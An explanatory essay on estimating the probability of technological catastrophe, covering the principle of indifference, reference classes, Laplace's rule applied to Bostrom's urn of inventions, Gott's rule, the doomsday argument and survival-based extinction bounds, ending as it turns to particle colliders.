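# Can the probability of a future technological hazard be derived from first principles, or does it rest on choosing data?

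## Deriving a probability and choosing data for one

The probability of a technological hazard is the chance that a technology will cause harm of a stated size within a stated time. Insurers and safety engineers have long estimated such chances for boilers, aircraft and power stations. More recently, a smaller group of philosophers, physicists and risk analysts has tried to do the same for dangers nobody has faced yet, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus. They mostly want to know how likely a new technology is to kill a large share of humanity this century.

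"A large share" needs a threshold before anyone can assign it a probability, and proposed thresholds vary. *Extinction of the Human Species*, a review of the field, cites one proposal that sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, that sets it at a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. An existential catastrophe is worse than either, because it means human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

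An analyst can estimate the probability of a future technological hazard in two ways. The first is a top-down estimate, which derives the probability from general principles or very broad features of the situation, for instance by picturing inventions as balls drawn from an urn. It needs no detailed record of similar events. The second is to count how often things went wrong in past cases and apply that frequency to the new one. This method depends on someone's choice of which past cases to count, even though it looks more modest than the first.

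### Equal chances for equal possibilities

The oldest tool for deriving a probability is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. Leibniz stated it in 1678 and thought that metaphysics could prove it. In the 1730s Daniel Bernoulli used it to argue that chance alone had not arranged the solar system. The orbits of all six known planets lay within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. Bernoulli had to assume, rather than observe, that every angle was equally likely and that the planets were independent of one another. Under those assumptions, each planet had one chance in twelve of lying so close, and the probability that all six did was (1/12)⁶, about 3 in 10 million.

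This kind of reasoning sometimes works well. A needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart should cross a line with probability 1/π, a little under a third, if every angle and every distance from the nearest line is equally likely. People have tried this many times, and the results agree with the prediction.

The principle of indifference can give conflicting probabilities when one situation has several equally good descriptions. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, a chapter on symmetry and probability, imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm, and asks for the probability that a cube has an edge under 1 cm. Equal probability over edge lengths gives 1/2. The same cubes have faces of up to 4 square centimetres, and an edge under 1 cm means a face under 1 square centimetre, so equal probability over areas gives 1/4. Volumes run up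 to 8 cubic centimetres, so equal probability over volumes gives 1/8. An analyst who knows nothing more about the factory has no reason to prefer length, area or volume, yet the principle was supposed to supply an answer in exactly that state of ignorance.

Henri Poincaré and the physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that closer attention to symmetry would rescue the principle. Nothing about the factory depends on whether one measures in centimetres or inches, so the probabilities should not change when every length is multiplied by a constant. Essentially only one distribution, called log-uniform, has that property. It gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a value between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the chance of an edge under 2 cm is then log 2/log 3, or 0.631. In terms of area, this is the chance that a face between 1 and 9 square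 centimetres is under 4, which is log 4/log 9, again 0.631. The two answers now agree, but the range cannot start at zero, so the original question about edges of anything up to 2 cm still has no answer.

The repair also fails in a slightly more complex example. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least half of the mixture is water is 0.267 under a log-uniform distribution over water's share of the total, but 0.5 under a log-uniform distribution over the ratio of wine to water. Converting a share to a ratio involves addition as well as multiplication, and no single distribution is invariant under both. Jaynes conceded that the wine-and-water problem remains ambiguous.

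The same thing happens with hazards. Suppose an analyst knows only that the yearly chance of catastrophe from some invention lies between one in a million and one in a hundred. The analyst could spread probability evenly over that range, or evenly over ratios, so that each tenfold range is equally likely, and could claim either way to have assumed nothing. The first method gives a middle value of about one in 200 a year, or 39% over a century. The second gives one in 10,000 a year, or 1% over a century.

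Van Fraassen concludes that the principle is a useful reminder to look for symmetries but cannot serve as a rule for fixing probabilities in advance of experience. In his view, even an unambiguous rule would match real frequencies only by luck. That seems right, but it still leaves some room for derivation. The needle calculation succeeds because turning the floor through any angle leaves the problem unchanged, and a person who knows how needles fall has good reason to believe that. Whether the probability of a technological hazard can be derived therefore depends on whether anyone knows enough about the technology to say which changes of description make no difference.

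### Which past cases count

An analyst who gives up on deriving a probability and uses records instead faces a similar problem. To estimate the chance that a particular aircraft crashes on its next flight, one could use the crash rate for all aircraft, for this model, or for this airline over the last ten years. Each of these groups is a reference class, a set of past cases treated as similar enough to the new case for their frequency to apply to it. The aircraft belongs to all of them, but their crash rates differ, and arithmetic alone can't determine which to use. John Venn had recognized the problem by 1876. His example was a consumptive Englishman of fifty who wants to know his odds of reaching sixty-one, given that the death rate for English people of fifty differs from the rate for consumptives.

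The second choice is the exposure, the quantity against which one counts events. Two airlines can rank differently by crashes per flight than by crashes per mile, because take-off and landing carry much of the danger and a short-haul airline does more of both per mile. For other hazards, the exposure might be years, reactor-years or dollars of output.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that everybody has this problem, not only frequentists, who take a probability to be a frequency within some class of events. On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible cases that are favourable, and someone has to decide how to divide up the cases, as in the cube factory example. On the logical account, it is the support that evidence lends to a claim, and someone has to settle what the evidence is and in what language to state it. On the propensity account, it is the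 tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, and that tendency changes with how much the description of the set-up includes, such as whether it covers only the aircraft or also its tired crew and the wet runway.

Subjectivists, for whom a probability is a person's degree of belief, can avoid choosing data by asking only that a person's beliefs be consistent with each other. But then a forecaster who gives a flight a 90% chance of crashing can be just as consistent as one who gives it one in ten million, and it is hard to see why a passenger should act on either number. If subjectivists add that belief ought to follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar argument against a proposal that doctors should read probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient,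 pointing out that the doctor still has to decide which objective considerations bear on that patient.

Hájek's own solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of a crash given the model and the chance given the airline are different quantities, so they do not contradict each other. This removes the paradox, but Hájek admits that the practical difficulty remains, because the passenger still has to act on one of them.

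Fixing the class by including every relevant feature and no others requires deciding, for example, that maintenance matters and paint does not. Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, doubts that this can be done without circularity, because it is unclear what evidence is relevant without already appealing to probabilities. Each added feature also makes the class smaller. An airline with forty flights and no crashes has a very relevant record, but that record gives almost no information about the airline's crash risk.

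The most promising reply comes from recent work in machine learning. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, separate the problem of finding one individual probability from the problem of making many predictions at once, and argue that scale helps. If two models disagree about thousands of patients, statisticians can use the patients' outcomes to show that at least one model is wrong, estimate roughly by how much, and correct it. They can then learn from data what is relevant. But Roth and Tolbert say that statistical tools cannot settle the individual case, and a catastrophe in this century is such a case, because a forecaster cannot check a grouping of technologies against thousands of centuries.

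### Records from weaker technologies

New technology adds a difficulty that the aircraft example lacks, which is growth in technological potency, or how much a technology enables its users to do, including how much harm. Growing exposure is easy to handle, at least on paper, because twice as many flights should mean twice as many crashes. Growing potency is harder to handle because it changes the risk that each unit of exposure carries. A table of every accidental explosion up to 1944 contains nothing the size of a hydrogen bomb, however many years it spans, since nobody then could have caused one. The past cases come from technologies weaker than the one being judged, so the analyst has to say how the frequency and size of accidents change with potency, which the old record alone cannot show.

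The historical record can also make a new danger look too large, because safety standards tend to rise. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, report corrections in both directions for biological risks. One researcher wants to adjust for improving laboratory safety, while another argues that air travel, megacities and factory farming are reasons to expect worse than history suggests.

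Asteroids make a useful contrast. *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) draws on earlier work on the impact hazard to derive a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million for an impact large enough to cause extinction, or about 1 in 100,000 per century. No one has witnessed such an impact, but small impacts are common, older ones have left craters, and astronomers can use telescopes to count the objects whose orbits cross Earth's. The number of asteroids falls roughly as a fixed power of their size (a power law), so counts of the many small ones help estimate the number of large ones. The orbits can be calculated from mechanics, and the energy of a collision from mass and speed.

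Near misses also help in estimating a probability. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids of a certain size that have a true probability of 0.004 a year of striking Earth. A hundred years of records would contain no strike about two times in three, and an analyst who counted only strikes would then put the risk too low. Counting the asteroids that pass close by gives a much better estimate. If their paths are spread evenly around the planet, roughly one in a hundred of those that come within ten Earth radii of its centre should hit it, and gravity raises the share somewhat.

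Estimating the risk from asteroids still requires some judgement. Whether a given impact would kill everyone depends on smoke, harvests and food stores, which astronomy does little to predict. Any past impact that had killed everyone would also have left nobody to record it, so the human record understates the risk (a bias called the anthropic shadow). But today's asteroids are much like those of a million years ago and no more potent, so an old crater is good evidence about the next one. Theory and the record of past impacts together give a probability that a government can use in its planning.

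### How analysts have gone about it

Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and sorted the methods behind them, along with some that nobody had yet applied, into four families. The first is purely analytical. Its best-known member is the doomsday argument, which treats the present as a random moment in the span of human history. There is then a 2.5% chance that we are in the last fortieth of that span, so a species about 200,000 years old has at most a 2.5% chance of dying out within roughly 5,100 years. Another version counts people instead of years, and one estimate from this family of arguments gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. These derivations also depend on a choice of reference class, because the reasoner has to decide what the present is a random sample of.

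The second family consists of models. Some extrapolate from past events. Others use fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures of parts combine into failure of the whole, or Bayesian networks, which also allow for dependence between the parts. A few adapt large scientific models, such as climate models. The third family consists of opinions, collected from one person or from a survey. Forty-five percent of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. The fourth family consists of structured methods that aim to improve opinions. These include weighting experts by their results on test questions, having them revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons ("enhanced solicitation"), and letting people trade on the outcome in a prediction market.

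The ratings below are the survey's own. A high mark under "Uncertainty" means that the method handles uncertainty well.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
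| Adapted large models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The survey's marks are informal judgements and should not be given much weight, but the low mark for extrapolation is well supported. Extrapolation gave an uncertain result even for solar storms, a hazard with physical data and no change in potency. Two researchers estimated how often the sun produces a storm as strong as the one of 1859, and one of them, after comparing the results, could conclude only that the chance was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

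Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) with the more basic complaint that most of the surveyed studies never gave the probability of an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is an event whose severity passes some threshold. To find its probability, one multiplies the chance of each event that might qualify, such as a nuclear war, by the chance that the event would be severe enough, then adds up the results. Most of the studies estimated only the first factor. Baum also noticed from the ratings that the methods with better results are harder to use. Baum argues that an estimate of the probability matters only when it could change a decision, and that one should take a precaution with no downside whatever the size of the risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox, in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020),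 accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease but thought that researchers could easily do better on both.

### Three views of the numbers

Some people think derivation can be enough. Jaynes asked whether it was "beyond our power to predict by 'pure thought'" how a simple experiment would come out, and the needle shows that the hope has some basis. For hazards, the view is most plausible where physical law constrains what can happen, and least plausible where the outcome depends on how people use an invention.

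Others hold that judgement about data is unavoidable but can still be good. Beard and colleagues, who take this view, want researchers to choose a method that suits their purpose and to explain their reasoning so that others can criticise or update it. They observe that many researchers do neither, partly because admitting uncertainty makes an expert look less credible. Defenders of this view need to explain how a sensible choice of reference class differs from a convenient one.

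Sceptics think such numbers are too weak to use, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued about forecasts of extinction from AI. Rowe and Beard, who do not reject all such estimates, grant that an overconfident estimate may do more damage than none. Whether an estimate is too weak depends on its use. An insurer needs an accurate figure, while a government choosing between two programmes may need only to know which danger is more likely. Rowe and Beard cite a 90% confidence range for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia of 0.001% to 7% a year, which is too wide for an insurer to price a policy. But even the bottom of that range is a hundred times the yearly chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike, so a planner could rank the two dangers, given some estimate of how likely such a war is to kill as many people as the asteroid would.

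## The urn of inventions and Laplace's rule

The best-known top-down picture of technological danger comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

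In his main example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb that uses one turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. If a metal object, two sheets of glass and an electric current had been enough, any science student could have destroyed a city, and a few people would have done it. In Bostrom's view, this invention was a grey ball because of luck, not careful policy.

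The words "by default" refer to a world governed roughly as today's is. States cannot watch everybody, no global authority can reliably settle conflicts between them, and some people would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom sets the threshold for destruction below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it does not.

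Bostrom gives no probability of drawing one. *Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024), a journal article, tries to quantify the risk. Robert Harling made a simpler attempt in a web forum post, *A toy model for technological existential risk* (2020), which combines the urn with a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1774. Harling offered the result tentatively and asked readers for corrections, but the model is still worth working through because its simplicity makes every assumption visible.

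### From the urn to a formula

Let θ be the share of black balls in the urn. For a given θ, if the draws are independent, the chance of n harmless draws in a row is (1−θ)ⁿ. Since θ is unknown, Laplace's method applies the principle of indifference and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This uniform distribution is the prior, the distribution assigned before looking at the evidence.

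After n harmless draws, Bayes's theorem reweights each value of θ in proportion to (1−θ)ⁿ, so large shares of black balls lose almost all their weight. The chance that the next m draws are harmless too is the average of (1−θ)ᵐ over the reweighted values:

∫(1−θ)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dθ ÷ ∫(1−θ)ⁿ dθ = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the integral of (1−θ)ᵏ over that range is 1/(k+1), so the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n+m+1). For a single draw it is 1/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for an event that has never happened.

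The philosopher John Norton recounts how Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, using 5,000 years of recorded history, about 1.8 million days, to calculate odds for a bet that the sun would rise again. Laplace also recognised that the rule does not suit someone who knows something about why the sun rises.

### Four ways to count the draws

Harling asked how likely the next century of invention is to produce a black ball, which in this model means extinction. With one draw for every year since farming began, n is 10,000 and m is 100, and the formula gives 100/10,101, or 1%. But most technology is recent. If the record starts around 1750, n is only 250, and the chance rises to 100/351, or 28%.

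Population has grown too, so Harling next counted person-years. People have lived about 620 billion person-years since 1750 and might live a trillion more in the next century (ten billion people for a hundred years), which gives a 62% chance of extinction. Finally, Harling counted economic output, with one draw per billion dollars. The world has produced about $3.94 quadrillion since 1750 (3.94 million draws) and would produce $37.6 quadrillion over the next century (37.6 million draws) if output grew by 2% a year, which gives a 90% chance.

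So the same urn, formula and safe record can give anything from 1% to 90%. Harling tried different units and noticed that the size of a draw made little difference, but had not shown why. Dividing the top and bottom of m/(n+m+1) by n gives (m/n)/(1+m/n+1/n). When n is large, 1/n is negligible, so the probability depends almost entirely on the ratio m/n. Counting output in millions of dollars instead of billions multiplies both n and m by a thousand, so the ratio stays the same.

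The unit matters only when there are few draws. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be free of earthquakes. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. As the decade is divided into more trials, the probability falls towards a limit of 1/2.

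Converting years into dollars, by contrast, changes the ratio m/n, which is 0.01 for years since farming, 0.4 for years since 1750, 1.6 for person-years and 9.5 for output. Each measure of exposure assumes that the danger has been proportional to it. Counting years since farming assumes that a year in the Bronze Age was as likely as 2020 to produce a civilisation-ending invention, which is hard to believe. Counting output allows for faster invention, but it gives a billion dollars of haircuts the same weight as a billion dollars of laboratory work. It also assumes that a dollar's worth of activity is no more dangerous now than in 1750, although technology has become far more powerful. The urn model gives no reason to prefer one measure over another.

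Counting output also has the odd consequence that a longer record without a catastrophe need not lower the estimate. If output had always grown by 2% a year and continued to do so, each century's output would be about 6.2 times everything produced before it, and the formula would give 86% every time. An analyst in the year 2500, after almost five more centuries without a catastrophe, would still get 86% for the next century, because the output expected in that century would have grown in proportion to all past output.

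Experience since 2020 gives little reason to prefer one count over another. On Harling's inputs, the chance of drawing a black ball by the end of 2026 was about 16% under the output version and about 2% under the version with years since 1750. Humanity's survival so far favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.2.

Even the number of black balls drawn so far, which Harling put at zero, involves some judgement. A technology can do its damage long after its invention, so a ball that looks grey today may turn out to be black. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Someone who believes that estimate might reasonably hesitate to count nuclear weapons as a harmless draw. Real inventions are also not independent draws, since some, such as vaccines, make others safer. Harling also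 worried that black balls might lie deeper in the urn, in which case we can infer little about later draws from safe early ones.

### Changing the prior

The seemingly neutral choice to give every share of black balls equal weight means being 90% confident, before any draw, that more than a tenth of all inventions destroy the civilisation that makes them. The first draw then has a 50% chance of being black. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, another forum post, gives this as the reason the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. Under this prior, the chance of surviving the 250 years after 1750 was 1 in 251 with one draw a year, and about 1 in 3.9 million with one draw per billion dollars.

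The beta distribution is a more flexible prior, with two parameters, a and b. Setting both to 1 gives Laplace's uniform prior. Lowering a puts more weight on shares of black balls close to zero, while b acts like extra harmless draws. When n is large, b hardly matters, and the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is approximately 1−(n/(n+m))ᵃ. With a = 1/2, a common choice among statisticians, Harling's 28% falls to about 15% and the 90% to about 69%.

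Any beta prior gives zero probability to the urn containing no black balls, because a share of exactly zero is a single point on a continuous scale. No number of harmless draws can raise that probability. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan pointed out an odd consequence in 1847. If 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way. De Morgan thought this conflicted with all our notions and explained that people bring other knowledge to such questions, including the belief that nature follows uniform laws.

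In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a remedy, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) recovers and corrects. Applied to the urn, it assigns some probability, say 1/2, to there being no black balls, and spreads the rest evenly over the possible shares of black balls. A run of n harmless draws is certain if there are no black balls, and has probability 1/(n+1) if their share could be anything. The record therefore favours an urn without black balls by a factor of n+1, and the probability that any exist drops from 1/2 to 1/(n+2). Multiplying that by Laplace's m/(n+m+1) gives the probability of drawing at least one in the next m draws. For the years since 1750, this is 1/252 × 28%, or about 0.1%.

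Harling asked how other priors would change the results but did not calculate the changes. In the table below, the uniform column contains Harling's figures. The other columns are new calculations that apply the formulas above to the same inputs.

| What is counted | m/n | Uniform prior | a = 1/2 | a = 1/10 | Even odds of no black ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
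| Years since 1750 | 0.4 | 28% | 15% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Person-years since 1750 | 1.6 | 62% | 38% | 9% | 1 in a trillion |
| Output since 1750, in $ billions | 9.5 | 90% | 69% | 21% | 1 in 4 million |

The last column is strange because the largest exposures no longer give the largest risks. The result again depends on the size of the unit. For the period since 1750, the chance is about 1% with one draw per decade, 0.1% with one per year and 0.0003% with one per day. These calculations all describe the same quiet history, but under the uniform prior, surviving 91,000 daily draws looks far more surprising than surviving 25 draws of a decade each, so it counts as much stronger evidence that the urn is safe.

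Putting half one's credence on an urn with no black balls resembles a proposal by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, who wanted to reserve prior weight for the all-or-none cases. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited (2008)* quotes his reason, that a population may be homogeneous "on account of some general rule". That makes sense for sunrises, where there is a law to discover. It is harder to imagine a law of nature that stops anyone from ever building something able to wreck civilisation, and Bostrom's version of 1933 is meant to show how easily things could have gone otherwise. A more defensible position is that black balls may be extremely rare, which a small value of *a* expresses without reserving prior weight for zero. But no principle determines how small *a* should be, and lowering it from 1/2 to 1/10 reduces the 15% to 3%.

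### Gott's random moment

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at a formula very similar to Laplace's without using urns. In 1993 he took the version of the doomsday argument that treats the present as a random moment and applied it to anything whose age is known. Something n years old will end within the next m years only if at least n/(n+m) of its life has already passed. The chance of that is 1−n/(n+m), or m/(n+m).

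This is Laplace's result without the 1 in the denominator, and the two formulas converge as time is divided into ever smaller draws. Gott applied the rule to Stonehenge, the Berlin Wall, *Nature* magazine and 44 New York plays, among other things. Over the next century, it gives a 0.05% chance of extinction for a human species 200,000 years old and a 29% chance of ending for an industrial civilisation 250 years old.

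The physicist Carlton Caves thinks that Gott confused two different questions. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves explains that half of all things in progress must be in the first half of their lives, which is true but trivial. Once someone knows a particular thing's age, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind tend to last. Applied to a one-month-old baby, Gott's rule gives a 2.5% chance of death by the next day.

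In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves bet that each dog would not live to twice its age, and gave Gott odds of two to one. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of living that long, so Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average. Gott declined. All six dogs died before reaching twice their 1999 ages, so Caves would have won every bet.

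The formula follows from a prior in which the density of possible lifetimes falls as one over the square of the lifetime. Caves considers this prior sensible for a phenomenon with no identifiable time scale. Dogs have a time scale, and technological danger probably does too. At the 2% growth that Harling assumes, output doubles every 35 years, so an analyst who thinks that danger rises with output already knows of a relevant time scale.

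### The doomsday argument

The philosopher John Leslie defended the version of the argument that counts people instead of years. *The Noonday Argument (2021)* explains that this version treats a person's birth rank, the number of humans born earlier, as a random draw from the ranks of everyone who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and both initially looked equally likely. Any particular early rank is a thousand times more probable under the smaller total, so Bayes's theorem gives a 99.9% probability to the smaller total, and thus to a shorter future.

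Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, turned this doomsday argument into a yearly risk. An established objection is that we are more likely to exist at all in a universe with many observers, and that this cancels the argument. Simpson also lets the number of civilisations vary. A universe can then have many observers because it has many small civilisations, so there is no reason to think ours will be large. Assuming 140 million births a year, Simpson gets a 13% chance that humanity dies out by 2100 and even odds of lasting about 700 more years, and concludes that the annual risk exceeds 0.2%.

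Simpson's result has the same form as Harling's. If we ignore uncertainty about the number of past births, n, Simpson's formula gives a probability of m/(n+m) that humanity ends within the next m births. With 100 billion past births and 14 billion more over the next century, that is about 12%. In effect, Simpson has added a row to Harling's table that measures exposure in births and uses a record going back to the first humans.

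Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, calls the dependence on a reference class the biggest problem with such arguments, since a person could be treated as a random mammal or a random philosopher as easily as a random human. Simpson replies that having several possible classes does no harm, and offers an analogy with latitude. Simpson was born at about 56° north. Someone born there who knew nothing about the land further north could count the people born to the south in Scotland, in Europe or in the world, and each count would give a reasonable estimate of how many in that class were born to the north.

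Simpson warns only against choosing a nearby landmark in hindsight. Few people live between Scotland and a landmark just to its south, but that does not mean few live to the north. For the same reason, the small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons is not evidence of an imminent end.

The latitude example works because each class is used to estimate a different quantity. The number of Scots born further north is separate from the number of Europeans born further north, so the estimates cannot conflict. Estimates of extinction can conflict, because everyone born from now on will belong to the classes of humans, people born since farming began and people born since 1750. If humanity dies out, all three classes end on the same day. Gott's formula, counting in years, puts the probability of this happening in the next century at 0.05%, 1% and 29% respectively.

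Simpson could answer that farming and 1750 are landmarks chosen in hindsight. That objection is fair and would disqualify all four of Harling's calculations, but it would still leave open how to measure exposure. For the class of all humans, which involves no recent landmark, counting years gives 0.05% a century and counting births gives about 12%. Simpson has a reason to prefer births, since the person making the forecast is a random person, not a random year. But Simpson also mentions that the right unit might be a moment of someone's experience, which would give longer lives more weight.

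Simpson's advice also discards the information that matters most for technology. Someone who followed it would have calculated almost the same risk in 1940 and 1960, despite the arrival of the hydrogen bomb, because the births in between were few compared with all earlier ones. An analyst who thinks that 1945 changed the risk needs a reason based on what nuclear weapons can do, and is then no longer relying on birth ranks.

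Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, rejects the whole method, objecting to treating today's people as a random sample of all people, past and future. Responding to Simpson's analogy, Lampton (2020), in *Doomsday*, adds that we know how people are spread over latitudes but have no data on future births. This does not quite answer the analogy, since Simpson's imagined observer knows nothing of the north either. Lampton's better point is that a short future and a long one both contain the first 100 billion people, so the fact that those people have lived is not evidence for one over the other. The doomsday argument needs the extra premise that each of us is a random draw from the final total, and no experiment could test that premise.

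### What survivors can learn

All these methods treat survival as evidence of safety. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, commenting on Harling's post, pointed out that this evidence is weakened by the anthropic shadow, which also affects the asteroid record. Suppose the true chance of extinction since 1750 had been 10% a year. Humanity would almost certainly be gone, but the inhabitants of any world that had survived those 250 years could apply Laplace's rule and put the next year's risk at about 0.4%, when it was still 10%.

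Harling replied that Bostrom's threshold is lower than extinction, so the problem may not arise. If an invention had killed 15% of humanity, the other 85% would have recorded it. The absence of such an event is therefore better evidence than the absence of an extinction. But an analyst who lowers the threshold is then estimating the probability of a different and presumably more likely event.

For natural hazards, this bias has a limited effect. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they all but rule out that rate. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten. If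 the record covers the whole genus *Homo*, at about 2 million years, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance is 1 in 870,000.

They then modelled the survivors' bias. If species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years but typically needed a million years to develop science, hardly any would get that far. Those that did would have developed science unusually quickly, and they would look back on a history of about 1,000 years. Our history of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of a low extinction rate. When a single chance step leads to science, correcting for the bias raises the upper bounds by less than a factor of two. The method fails only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible. Their bounds also agree with the fossil record of other mammals and early humans.

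This is probably the most successful use of a survival record in the field, and it needs no prior over extinction rates. The analyst still has to choose between the record of our species and that of our genus, but the choice changes the bound only tenfold, and either way the risk of natural extinction is about 0.1% a century or less. The method works because our ancestors faced the same threats from asteroids and volcanoes for the whole period, so the risk has stayed the same or fallen.

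That condition fails for new technology, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for risks such as nuclear or biological warfare. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving that long if the extinction rate were 2.8% a year. The same method therefore gives an upper bound of 2.8% a year, compared with their 1 in 87,000, and a rate that high would mean a 94% chance of extinction over a century. For a technology that nobody has built yet, there is no record, so the method gives no bound.

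### How far objective priors can go

Jaynes makes the best case for deriving a prior instead of choosing one. He argues that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Suppose disasters happen at a constant but unknown rate. The choice between measuring that rate per day or per year is arbitrary, so the prior should be log-uniform, as with the iron cubes, with a density proportional to one over the rate.

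Sevilla and Erdil applied this symmetrical prior to earthquakes. Suppose S events have occurred in a period of length T that begins with the first of them. The method leaves the first event out of the count and adds an imaginary one, so the count is still S. The chance of no events in a further period t is then (1+t/T)^(−S). In 2022 they calculated the chance that Chile would have another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. Using only the last three such earthquakes, the symmetrical prior gave 62% and Laplace's rule, applied month by month, gave 76%. Using the last 14, going back to 1906, the symmetrical prior gave 56% and Laplace's rule, applied year by year, gave about 60%.

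These figures leave out the imaginary event. Including it would raise the 62% to 77%, but the 56% only to 58%, because one imaginary earthquake makes less difference when the list of real ones is long.

A defender of Jaynes can fairly claim that this approach explains why the size of the unit should not matter, which Harling had found only by trial. The defender can also claim that it makes disagreement useful, because an analyst who finds the derived answer absurd must know something the derivation left out and can then say what it is.

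The symmetry covers only conversions that multiply every period by the same number, such as years into days. Because output grew, converting years into dollars of output multiplies later periods by more, so the symmetry cannot settle whether to count years or dollars. Other ways of deriving an objective prior also depend on how the problem is described. Jaynes championed maximum entropy, which chooses the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows. A commenter on *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession* points out that this yields Laplace's uniform prior only if one describes the urn by its share of black balls, rather than, for example, by the odds of drawing one.

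The derivation fails when no disaster has happened yet. With S at zero and no imaginary event, the formula gives the chance of no disaster as (1+t/T)⁰, which is 1, so a disaster would be impossible however long one waited. Sevilla and Erdil call this absurd, so they add an imaginary event, which makes the chance of a disaster t/(T+t), the same as Gott's formula. They support the addition with two further derivations, but one of these is the limit of Laplace's own rule, which already includes an imaginary event. They also warn that the addition makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the rule gives poor guidance when there is reason to expect a long wait.

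The parameter a in the beta prior acts as the number of imaginary events. For the years since 1750, one imaginary catastrophe gives a risk of about 29% for the next century, half of one gives 15%, and none gives zero. For earthquakes in Chile, the real events eventually make this choice unimportant. We can't collect a similar record of extinctions, so the choice of a determines the estimated risk.

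Benétreau-Dupin proposes representing ignorance with a family of priors instead of a single one. This is more honest, but for the urn, a family that includes every reasonable value of *a* would give probabilities ranging from almost zero to well over a half. Sempere suggested working out how particular technologies could lead to extinction, and studying close calls where the technology already exists. This approach is less general than the urn, but it lets an analyst use what people know about each technology.

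## Particle colliders: a risk bound from physical theory

Particle colliders are the best candidate for deriving a hazard's probability from first principles. A collider accelerates beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and makes them collide, and physicists have very accurate theories of most of what happens next. Human behaviour, which makes other technologies hard to predict, hardly matters once the beams meet.

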